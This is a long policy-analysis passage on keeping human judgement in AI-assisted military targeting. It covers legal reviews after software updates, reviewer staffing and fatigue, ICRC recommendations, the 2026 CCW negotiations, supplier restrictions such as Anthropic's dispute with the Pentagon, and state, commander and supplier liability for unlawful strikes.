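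Assaad and Dorsey suggest that Lavender and Gospel could have satisfied the formal criteria of a legal review, because the main problem was how people used them. Article 36 covers a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so whether a review can catch that kind of problem depends on what the reviewer treats as expected use. If a force plans for each officer to approve forty targets a night, spending 20 seconds on each, that is the expected use, and the reviewer should ask for a trial at that speed. A review that assumes a careful analyst with an hour per target would approve a different use from the one the force plans.

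Companies often hold the information that reviewers need. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Goussac and Liivoja, Lieber Institute, 2025) notes that contracts and trade secrets can keep performance data from the state. A state buying a system can make access to this data a condition of the contract. It cannot simply accept the seller's assurance that the product is lawful, because the duty to review remains with the state. *Collaboration without over reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) warns that states may depend too much on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

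Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, points out that the law gives developers abstract principles, which many of them lack the legal expertise to turn into specifications. For example, an engineer needs "take feasible precautions" translated into a requirement such as "show the date of the newest image, and warn the user if it is more than 48 hours old". States usually keep their reviews secret, so they learn little from one another about which specifications work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practice on testing, legal review and auditing.

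### When an update reopens the question

A legal review covers the system as it was when the reviewer examined it, but software may change every few weeks. Buchan thinks a state must review a system again after a "material change". Making a drone lighter to save fuel, for example, would not count. The British defence ministry sets a lower threshold, requiring further review after any change in a system's use or capability, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano borrow a distinction between "significant" and "minor" changes from the law on cyber weapons. They add that repeated reviews may be necessary even during fighting.

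The size of a change in the code is a poor guide to its importance. Bruun and Goussac list the threshold at which software classifies something as a target among the design choices that matter for IHL. In the earlier example, a classifier searching a million people flagged 18,000 fighters and 49,000 others. Suppose someone lowers the threshold, without rewriting any code, so that the classifier finds 95% of fighters instead of 90% but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else instead of 5%. The list gains 1,000 fighters and 49,000 other people, and the share of fighters falls from 27% to 16%, which makes it very different from the list that was reviewed.

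Since a force can't repeat a trial of 120 shifts after every update, it can run the new version overnight on a fixed set of old cases, kept secret from the developer, and compare the results with the previous version's. If the number or kind of errors has changed, or if the screen looks different, officers need to take part in a new trial. If staff want to use the software for a new task, both the testers and the lawyers need to review it again, even if the program hasn't changed.

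## How can commanders and staffs make sure that checking happens?

A system that has passed every test can still be used by an officer who has twenty seconds to check each target. Commanders decide how many targets to attack, how many people review them and what happens to an officer who refuses one. Seven of the ICRC's recommendations on decision-support systems concern these choices.

### Limits to set before the first target

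The ICRC wants armed forces to ask whether they should use a system at all before asking how to use it. If they do use it, they should restrict it to the tasks and settings for which testers and lawyers have examined it. The ICRC also says armed forces must never build these systems into the command and control of nuclear weapons, or let a system's recommendations feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

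A staff could break the second rule without noticing. Suppose it has approval for a program that lists suspected fighters, and separate approval for a drone that can search for a target sent to it electronically. If a software update connects the two, the staff has created what the ICRC wants to forbid, although neither approval covered the combination. Someone therefore has to review the connections between systems as well as each system.

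The ICRC also asks for written operating procedures and specific training for every user. Users should learn how the system produces its outputs, where it fails, how an enemy could deceive it and how easily people over-trust it. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices from the Danish-led AutoPractices research project and 49 outside participants, adds that exercises should include ambiguous cases and outright failures. The cadet experiment gives some reason to hope that training helps, but nobody has shown this for serving targeting staff.

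### When two reports are really one

The ICRC says users must check an output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never rely on it alone. A file with many items can give the impression that someone has done this, even when the items all come from one source. Suppose an intercepted phone call links the trucks at the warehouse to a launch site. An analyst writes a report on the call, a fusion program uses the call to raise the building's score, and a language model includes both in its summary. The officer sees three items that point to rockets, but if the interpreter misheard the call, all three contain the same error.

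Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any report, that the building holds rockets. Suppose also that a source of this kind reports rockets at 80% of the buildings that hold them and at 20% of those that don't. One report raises the chance to 63%. A second report from another such source, with independent errors, raises it to 87%, but a second report based on the same call leaves it at 63%. An officer who counts the call twice will think the risk of bombing a building without rockets is 13%, when it is 37%.

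Two programs that analyse the same drone video provide only a limited check on each other. One may catch the other's misreading of the picture, but both will miss anything that a tree hides from the camera. An enemy can also fool separate sensors by driving empty trucks past all of them. Staffs can test whether two reports are independent by asking whether a single mistake or trick could have produced both.

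People can also make separate observations dependent on one another by interpreting them all through the same belief. Before the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, American officials followed a Toyota for eight hours. According to CBS News, confirmation bias led them to see the activities of its driver, an aid worker, as hostile. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force's investigation, said that each new piece of information seemed to reaffirm the suspicion but could also have been "very benign", according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*. The eight hours of video added little because nobody had the job of proposing an innocent explanation.

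### A procedure for one recommended strike

Suppose the program recommends on Monday that the force bomb the warehouse at three on Thursday morning. A staff that followed the ICRC's recommendations might proceed like this:

1. An analyst opens the original video clips and the intercept, and separates what somebody observed from what the program inferred. The analyst must also be able to explain what data the program used, why it chose this building and what it cannot detect. Khyati Singh proposes a similar "comprehension test" in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026).
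2. A second analyst, who has not seen the score, finds out what the building is used for from a source that does not depend on the drone or the intercept. This could be a new satellite image, someone who knows the town, or a business directory that lists the bakery.
3. A "red team", which may be one person, argues against the strike. Perhaps the crates hold bread for a garrison, or the last truck took the rockets away.
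4. The legal adviser receives the original evidence, the notes from all three people and a list of what nobody knows. The adviser also sees the assumptions behind the casualty estimate, such as when the bakers start work, and the alternatives, such as attacking the trucks on an empty road.
5. The commander decides, and writes down why the building is a military objective and why the expected harm is not excessive. The approval carries conditions, for example that nobody is in the bakery.
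6. On Thursday a named officer watches live video for as long as it is still possible to stop the attack.

Certain events should stop the process automatically, so that nobody needs the courage to interrupt it. The staff would pause if the two analysts disagreed, if all the evidence came from one source, if the newest image was more than 48 hours old, or if nobody had answered a warning about a protected site. If the live video was lost on Thursday, the attack would not go ahead.

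The analysts, the red team and the legal adviser could each put the file on hold, and only the commander could lift the hold, by giving a written reason. The officer watching the video could stop the attack without asking anyone. Singh would let an operator reject even a high-confidence recommendation on a "gut feeling". That is reasonable as long as gut feelings are used only to refuse a planned attack and never to approve one.

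The record should contain the software version, what each person saw on screen, the sources they opened, the time they spent, and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review.

### How many targets can a staff check?

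The full procedure could take several people most of a day. For a target that the staff examined months ago, a final review might take 20 minutes and cover the newest image, the list of protected sites, the casualty estimate and any open warnings.

At that rate, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the reported pace of the first day of the war with Iran, would require about 333 hours of review. Fourteen people would have to be reviewing at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that means 42 people, or 56 if each can concentrate on files for only six of the eight hours.

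Fourteen reviewers on duty at a time is the bare minimum, because almost 42 files arrive each hour and fourteen people can finish 42. If 100 files arrive in the first hour, 58 are still waiting at the end of it. If one target in ten needs two more hours of work, the total review time rises to 533 hours and the force needs 23 reviewers on duty at all times.

A force can check targets only as fast as its scarcest specialists can review them. Suppose a legal adviser needs ten minutes per file and three advisers are on duty at any time. They can review 18 files an hour, or 432 a day, however many analysts the force has. A commander who wants to attack 1,000 targets in a day must then bring in more lawyers, have the files reviewed earlier or accept a lower number. Cutting each review to four minutes would raise capacity to 1,080 files a day, but the commander would need evidence that the shorter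 review still finds the problems it is meant to find.

Software can produce proposals faster than a staff can review them. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the head of the American agency that runs Project Maven said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A force would need 334 people reviewing at once to give each decision 20 minutes.

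The slower pace of 1,000 a day would require 56 reviewers. If software really allows 20 people to match the output of the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003, adding those reviewers would reduce the staff saving by less than 3%.

### Does slowing down cost lives?

Commanders have good reason to object that checking takes time. While a staff reviews the file, the trucks may leave the warehouse, and the rockets may hit a city the next day. An enemy who checks less may also act first.

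The objection that there is no time to check is strongest when a system is defending against incoming fire. A ship's crew with fifteen seconds before a missile arrives can't consult a lawyer, so the checking has to happen earlier, when commanders decide where the system may fire, how it recognises friendly and civilian aircraft, and who may switch it to automatic mode. The crew then needs to know which alarms are likely to be false.

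The objection is much weaker for planned attacks, partly because it confuses how long each attack takes with how many attacks a force can carry out per day. A 20-minute review delays each attack by 20 minutes, but it does not reduce the daily number if enough reviewers work in parallel. If a campaign slows down, the force may have too few reviewers. The delay itself rarely matters when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

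A launcher that somebody has just found and that may fire within the hour falls between these cases. If it will probably fire in 40 minutes, a 20-minute review still leaves time to attack. If it will fire in five minutes, the commander may have to act on less information, and the lives at risk in the city are a reason to do so. Even then, one person can check the live picture for civilians while another prepares the weapon.

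In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart, a military adviser at the ICRC, and Hinds, a legal adviser there, argue that waiting gives an armed force time to see more, understand more and develop more options, such as warning civilians or moving other units into position (Stewart and Hinds, 2023). Some of this information takes time to appear, whatever software a force uses. To learn when the bakers arrive on weekdays, someone has to watch the bakery on several weekdays. After the Kabul strike, the American commander for the region said his forces had lacked the time to study such patterns. Old video of the city would not have replaced that study, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved.

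Supporters of the software reply that it leaves more time for patience by shortening the earlier steps. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people also gain understanding by working through those steps. A planner who receives a finished plan knows less about the town than one who spent a day building it. The saved hours make up for some of that lost understanding only if staff spend them studying the target.

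People will use any exception for urgent cases in cases that are not urgent. The Kabul attack counted as self-defence, yet officials had followed the car for eight hours. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said repeatedly warned against drawing general lessons from a strike made under such time pressure and threat. In his review, he nevertheless recommended a red team for this kind of rapid strike, which suggests that urgency does not always rule out a second opinion. A force could limit abuse by counting the attacks that use the urgent procedure and reviewing each one afterwards.

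The American plan for reducing civilian harm also covered major wars. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) note in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that it called for the Pentagon to be prepared in "any operating environment".

### Quotas, tired reviewers and senior officers

A good checking procedure can fail if superiors measure success by the number of targets approved. If a shift must deliver 40 approved targets and the program proposes 45, the reviewers can refuse only five, whatever the files contain. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) describes how numerical considerations often overshadow humanitarian ones in targeting. Commanders would do better to measure how many files each shift reviewed properly, and to count a refusal as a completed review.

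Fatigue also limits how many files a person can check properly. The major who approved forty strikes in a night would have needed 13 hours and 20 minutes to review each one for 20 minutes. In six hours of concentrated work, she could have reviewed 18. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress, so the last files of a night shift probably get the least scrutiny. The AutoPractices Project suggests modelling users' stress and fatigue when designing systems. A simpler measure is to cap the number of files per person and have a fresh reviewer recheck a few of the last ones.

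Rank is harder to deal with, because a captain may hesitate to hold up a target that a general has already called important. It helps if junior staff record their views before senior officers give theirs, and if approvals need a written reason just as refusals do. A commander who lifts a hold should have to notify a higher headquarters. None of this protects a captain whose next promotion depends on the same general, so someone other than the general should write the performance reports for at least the red team and the legal adviser.

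### Finding out afterwards

The ICRC recommends prompt reviews after operations to check how reliable the system's output was and how people responded to it. If a review finds a problem, the force should be able to suspend the system until developers have fixed the problem and testers and lawyers have examined the system again.

Such a review is impossible if nobody recorded what the software did. The US military accepts that its Maven-assisted strikes of February 2024 in Iraq and Syria unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars asked whether AI had helped choose the target of the strike that killed him. A spokesperson first said nothing indicated that AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was AI-assisted. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting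 technology.

The AutoPractices Project proposes a recorder like an aircraft's "black box", which would preserve data on malfunctions and what the people involved saw. That would help investigators after a known disaster, but measuring an error rate takes a large random sample of strikes. If investigators studied 100 strikes out of 1,000 and found no wrong target, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or some 30 wrong targets. They should also look at refusals, because if staff reject a program's suggestions half the time, either the program is bad or its suggestions are poorly explained.

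Reviews need people and records, too. In May 2026 the American commander of the war with Iran said that his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) notes that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

### Could the staff still do it by hand?

A force can suspend a faulty system only if its staff can work without it. If 20 people now do what 2,000 did, switching off the software in the middle of a war may stop most of the targeting, and the commander will be tempted to explain the fault away. Analysts who have only corrected files produced by a program may never have learned to build a file themselves, which makes them worse at noticing what is missing.

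The AutoPractices Project recommends continuous practice in cross-checking outputs, partly to prevent this loss of skill. A force could go further and have analysts build one file in 20 by hand before they see the program's version. At four hours per file, that would take 200 hours for every 1,000 targets. Comparing the two versions would also reveal errors that neither the analysts nor the program would have found alone.

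### What armed forces have tried

Several of these measures predate the current software. The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, issued in August 2022, directed the regional commands to set up red-team procedures, train staff to recognise cognitive bias, and publish rules on how certain an identification must be and what sources it needs. It also provided for small teams to study civilian life around possible targets. Each team might include an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner.

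The Pentagon carried out part of the plan. According to the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Army reopened a red-team school and held the first course in autumn 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. But the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the programme when senior officials proposed cutting it in February 2025. Before anyone announced a decision, the Army stopped funding the red-team instructors and the shared database, and other commands lost or reassigned staff.

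The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, reports that its civilian-protection centre had shrunk to nine people by 2026, although some commands kept part of their own teams. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

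Some opposition to the cuts came from inside the armed forces. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and divert staff from their normal duties. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the cuts may be partly reversed. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the centre was still operating with full-time staff and that its work should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

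Measures designed for AI have made less progress. The agency behind Maven has introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help later investigators if it stayed with the information into the target file. Black-box recorders, automatic suspension after errors, and a limit on the number of attacks based on the number of reviewers remain proposals.

It is also unclear how well the older measures worked. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and metrics to evaluate the effect of its plan. The Pentagon did not agree, and there is no published figure for how many mistaken strikes its red teams prevented.

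## What binds armed forces to keep human judgement, and who answers if they do not?

The Pentagon adopted its plan for reducing civilian harm voluntarily, so it could also cut the staff who carried it out. No treaty sets the number of people who must review a target list. The law of armed conflict does require the work those staff did, such as verifying targets, but leaves each government to organise it.

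Governments also make political commitments to one another, write national policies and sign contracts with suppliers. These differ in whom they bind and in whether they cover decision-support systems or only autonomous weapons.

| Source of the obligation | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every party to a conflict | Yes, because it governs the attack, whatever tools helped to prepare it |
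| Planned UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nobody, because they are recommendations | Those on military AI do, those on autonomous weapons do not |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | The states that endorsed it, politically but not legally | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | American forces, until the Pentagon changes it | Only software built into a weapon |
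| Contract terms | The buyer and the supplier | Only if the contract mentions it |

The law of armed conflict applies most widely but gives the least detail about checking, so a government that wants a more precise rule has to put it in a treaty, a policy or a contract.

### The November 2026 conference

In November 2026 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members act by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

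On 22 October, before the conference, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting. The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol in time for that year's annual meeting. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports.

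*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States favoured voluntary norms and wanted each state to impose its own controls. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and its procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. In Europe, Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the push for a binding protocol. France, Germany and Italy backed the October call, but the United Kingdom did not.

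Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text weakened during the final night. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the draft.

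The convention's expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it should be legally binding only after it has been drafted.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one, which asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The group has moved from drafting parts of an instrument to drafting the whole, but Russia or the United States can block the finished text in 2028 as easily as they blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026.

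Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Opponents could not veto the text, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States and Russia have never joined the mine ban.

A treaty might not help the officer at the screen in any case. The draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to a program that ranks warehouses. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a warehouse becomes one only through its use. Under this proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack the warehouse with the suspected rockets, but a program could still recommend the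 attack and an officer could approve it in twenty seconds.

If a strict rule covers autonomous weapons but no rule covers decision support, an armed force could therefore avoid the strict rule by adding a person whose approval is nominal. This is a reason to regulate both.

### Political commitments

The UN General Assembly deals with autonomous weapons and the wider military use of AI separately. In 2025 it considered a resolution on autonomous weapons that urged the convention's members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Resolution 80/58, adopted that December, concerns AI in the military domain as a whole, including decision support, and led to informal exchanges among governments and other groups in Geneva in June 2026. These exchanges put decision-support systems on the UN's agenda, but they were not treaty negotiations.

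The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023, also covers military AI in general. Among other things, it asks states to train the people who use or approve these systems so that they understand the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias is reduced. Human Rights Watch objects that this declaration and similar texts rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which could obscure states' existing duties under international law. The training commitment is more concrete than that criticism suggests, but the declaration has no inspections, so outsiders have little way to tell whether a state has kept the commitment.

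The United States and China have put even less in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

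The two governments could continue the discussion through a dialogue on AI, which the United States announced after an earlier summit in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026). But even if both governments signed an agreement with Bessent's wording, it would require little, because a major who approves forty strikes a night without opening a file is still "involved" in every one.

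### Better practice, new rules or a moratorium?

Governments that oppose a treaty say that existing law is enough and that armed forces should get better at applying it. They have a good case. The law already protected the school in Minab, and the target record would still have been out of date under a further prohibition. A force can also improve its screens, add reviewers and plant errors in trials without waiting for 128 governments to agree.

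But a force can abandon these measures just as easily, as the Pentagon's cuts show. A binding rule is harder to reverse. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* describes a joint appeal in August 2026 in which the United Nations and the ICRC said that weapons were developing at "record speed" and that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened. Their appeal was about autonomous weapons, but the pace is a problem for decision support too.

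A good rule for decision support is hard to write. A rule that "people must exercise judgement" would add little to the existing duty to verify. A rule that "two analysts must spend 20 minutes on every target" would be easy to check, but a ship's crew under missile attack could not follow it. The most promising rules probably lie between these two, such as a duty to record what each officer saw, or to confirm planned targets from a source that does not depend on the software.

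Human Rights Watch wants to stop the practice first. In June 2026 it joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would apply to decision support, because Human Rights Watch seeks a separate treaty for autonomous weapons. Before lifting it, states would have to:

- exclude unreliable data and data that somebody gathered in violation of human rights
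- keep the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle
- make sure that people deliberate and do not just approve what the system proposes
- require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are using the battlefield as a testing ground. Withdrawing a faulty system after a month of strikes does nothing for the people those strikes killed. Human Rights Watch also rejects time pressure as an excuse when a force created that pressure by choosing a faster system.

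A moratorium would also have drawbacks. Armed forces would probably keep attacking with older methods, which have also led to disasters, and some could lose software that helps them notice civilians. The forces that rely most on these systems are also the least likely to agree to one. In 2025 the British army tested Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system that its developers said could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

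The moratorium's wording also leaves unclear whether a program is still "the basis" of a decision if it finds a truck and an analyst then confirms it from the video and an independent source. A strict reading would stop much of what Maven does, while a loose one would let a force carry on as before and cite the officer's signature as evidence of human judgement. It is also unclear who would decide whether a system's pace is within its users' capacities, though trials with planted errors could test this.

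A government could support all three approaches at once by halting the riskiest uses, improving the rest and negotiating a treaty. The deeper disagreement is about which systems armed forces may use before a treaty exists. Supporters of existing law would let a force use a system that has passed the force's own legal review. Human Rights Watch would require states to show first that people can control the system.

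### Can a supplier set limits?

A company can also try to restrict how an armed force uses its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to the security of military systems.

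The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about them. A federal judge blocked the label on 26 March 2026, as Bechrakis recounts in *Code of War* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

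The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander would understandably not want a company to be able to alter or withdraw software during an operation. But any supplier that updates its models has a similar ability, whether or not it objects to how customers use them, and needs it to correct dangerous faults.

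Supporters of supplier limits can argue that developers know best where their models fail, and that a company may normally decline a sale. The main objection is that voters can remove a government that fights badly but have no say in a company's terms of use. Those terms can also change quickly. Bechrakis describes how OpenAI revised its policy to permit some defence work and then, after public criticism, clarified that its models should not directly facilitate lethal targeting. Another revision could remove that limit.

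Anthropic's two conditions would also have done little to prevent nominal approval. They covered only autonomous weapons and surveillance, so the Pentagon could have accepted both and still used Claude to summarise intelligence for officers choosing targets. The company would have struggled to check compliance, since its chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A contract could protect human judgement only if it covered decision support and let someone outside the chain of command see the records.

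### The state and the officer who approved

Suppose the major approves the strike on the warehouse after twenty seconds. The crates turn out to hold bread, and the bomb kills two bakers. Nobody looked for a second source, so the force failed to take feasible precautions and the attack is unlawful. Her colonel set the goal of forty approvals a night, and a company supplied the program.

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. The bakers' families would not need to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians, and it would not matter whether the mistake began with a person or a program.

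Collecting the compensation is much harder. States are often immune from claims in foreign courts, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage, but China had far more bargaining power than a baker's family does.

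Criminal responsibility is personal, and for the major it depends on what she knew and intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors would have to show she intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If she honestly believed the building was a rocket store, her failure to check was a serious breach of duty but probably not a war crime under the statute.

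The tribunal that tried Galić accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under the ICC's stricter general rule, the accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who thinks an attack might kill civilians, and doesn't care, could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

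It is harder to say what the major knew when she approves many targets. Suppose she knows that one in ten of the program's targets is wrong, and she approves forty. She should expect four mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. A prosecutor could say she knew she was approving attacks on civilians. Her lawyer could reply that she thought each building was nine times as likely to be a lawful target as a mistake.

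The lawyer's reply has some merit, because commanders can foresee errors in every large campaign, even one planned entirely by hand. The major's case is different because she did not make a feasible check that would have removed many of the mistakes. That is strong evidence that she failed to take precautions, but it doesn't prove that she intended to attack civilians.

The focus on knowledge can reward ignorance. The major would have been easier to convict if she had opened the file and seen the bakers' working hours. Courts can limit this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that she suspected something was wrong and chose not to look.

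Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness that is not a war crime. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Afghanistan, US Central Command announced that it had disciplined 16 people. None of them faced criminal charges, because investigators concluded that nobody had known they were attacking a hospital.

### The commander

The colonel may seem more blameworthy than the major because he made careful review impossible. Under command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower threshold than the one that applies to the major, so the colonel could not protect himself by refusing to read error reports.

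However, the doctrine requires a crime by the commander's forces, and software cannot commit one. If the major also lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the colonel to answer for. Prosecutors could instead try to hold the colonel responsible for his own part. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists other forms of participation, including joint perpetration, acting through another person, instigation, and aiding and abetting. These still require proof of the colonel's state of mind.

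In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use Gaza as a case study and argue that judges should adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to military AI systems. They prefer this to strict liability, under which a person is liable without proof of knowledge or intent. Their preference seems right for prison sentences, because strict liability could convict a commander who had done everything feasible. Strict liability makes more sense for compensation, which a state or company can owe even if no one has committed a crime.

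The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, allege that they are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) argues that judges assessing those attacks might examine how the military used AI targeting systems. The Rome Statute is more lenient towards civilian superiors than towards military commanders, because prosecutors must show that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

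Many cases will never reach the ICC. Iran has not joined the court, so the ICC could not try anyone for the Minab strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral.

### The supplier

The ICC cannot try the company that supplied the program. *Of Code and Consequence* recounts that states rejected a proposal to include companies when they drafted the Rome Statute, partly because many national legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable. The court can try executives and engineers as individuals. One precedent is the Zyklon B case of 1946, in which a British military court convicted two businessmen who had supplied poison gas to Nazi camps, after finding that they knew what the gas was for.

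A supplier is in a very different position if it sells targeting software for lawful attacks and some customers misuse it. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be convicted of aiding a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who knew that the casualty estimate ignored bakers, and told nobody, behaved badly but almost certainly did not act for that purpose.

A supplier's closer involvement during a war could strengthen the case against it. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) expects many AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from their makers, and some armed forces to depend on the makers' advice. A technician who adjusts the target threshold each night knows much more about its effects than one who delivered the software years ago. Working this closely with armed forces may also expose companies to attack.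 SIPRI notes that Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which raises the question of when a supplier's property becomes a lawful target.

Outside criminal law, the UN has guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflicts. These principles are not legally binding.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that accountability should cover the whole system of people and machines, because targeting errors usually come from a series of linked mistakes. For compensation and for fixing the fault, this works better than searching for one culprit. But a criminal court still has to decide what each defendant did and knew, and a long chain of small mistakes may contain no single act serious enough to punish.

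### When nobody can see the records

Each of these routes depends on evidence that the armed force usually holds. The families need to know which force dropped the bomb and what it checked. A prosecutor needs a record of whether the major's screen showed only "rocket store, 85%" or also "bakery on ground floor", because that bears on what the major knew. To hold the colonel responsible, someone has to show which error reports he received. A claim against the supplier requires the software version and any warnings that came with it.

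Some of this evidence is secret, and some is never recorded. Human Rights Watch points out that a system can be opaque because of how the model works, because of classification and trade secrets, or because nobody documented its use. A court can order the disclosure of classified records only if someone kept them. The US military's statement that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi is an example of missing documentation.

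Missing logs also affect criminal trials and compensation claims differently. In a criminal trial, doubt benefits the accused, so a force that records nothing makes its officers harder to convict. When families claim compensation, judges could instead assume that the missing record would have supported the families' case. That would give governments a reason to keep logs, provided a court had jurisdiction over the claim.

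An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for armed forces to disclose in post-strike reviews what role algorithms played, and for independent investigators with guaranteed access, on the model of international aviation rules. Air accident investigators aim to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to admit mistakes. The same approach to targeting might persuade the major to explain why she never opened the file. But if prosecutors could not use her explanation, the inquiry might do the most to fix the procedure while doing little to help convict anyone. Governments would have to decide in advance which records investigators must share with a court.
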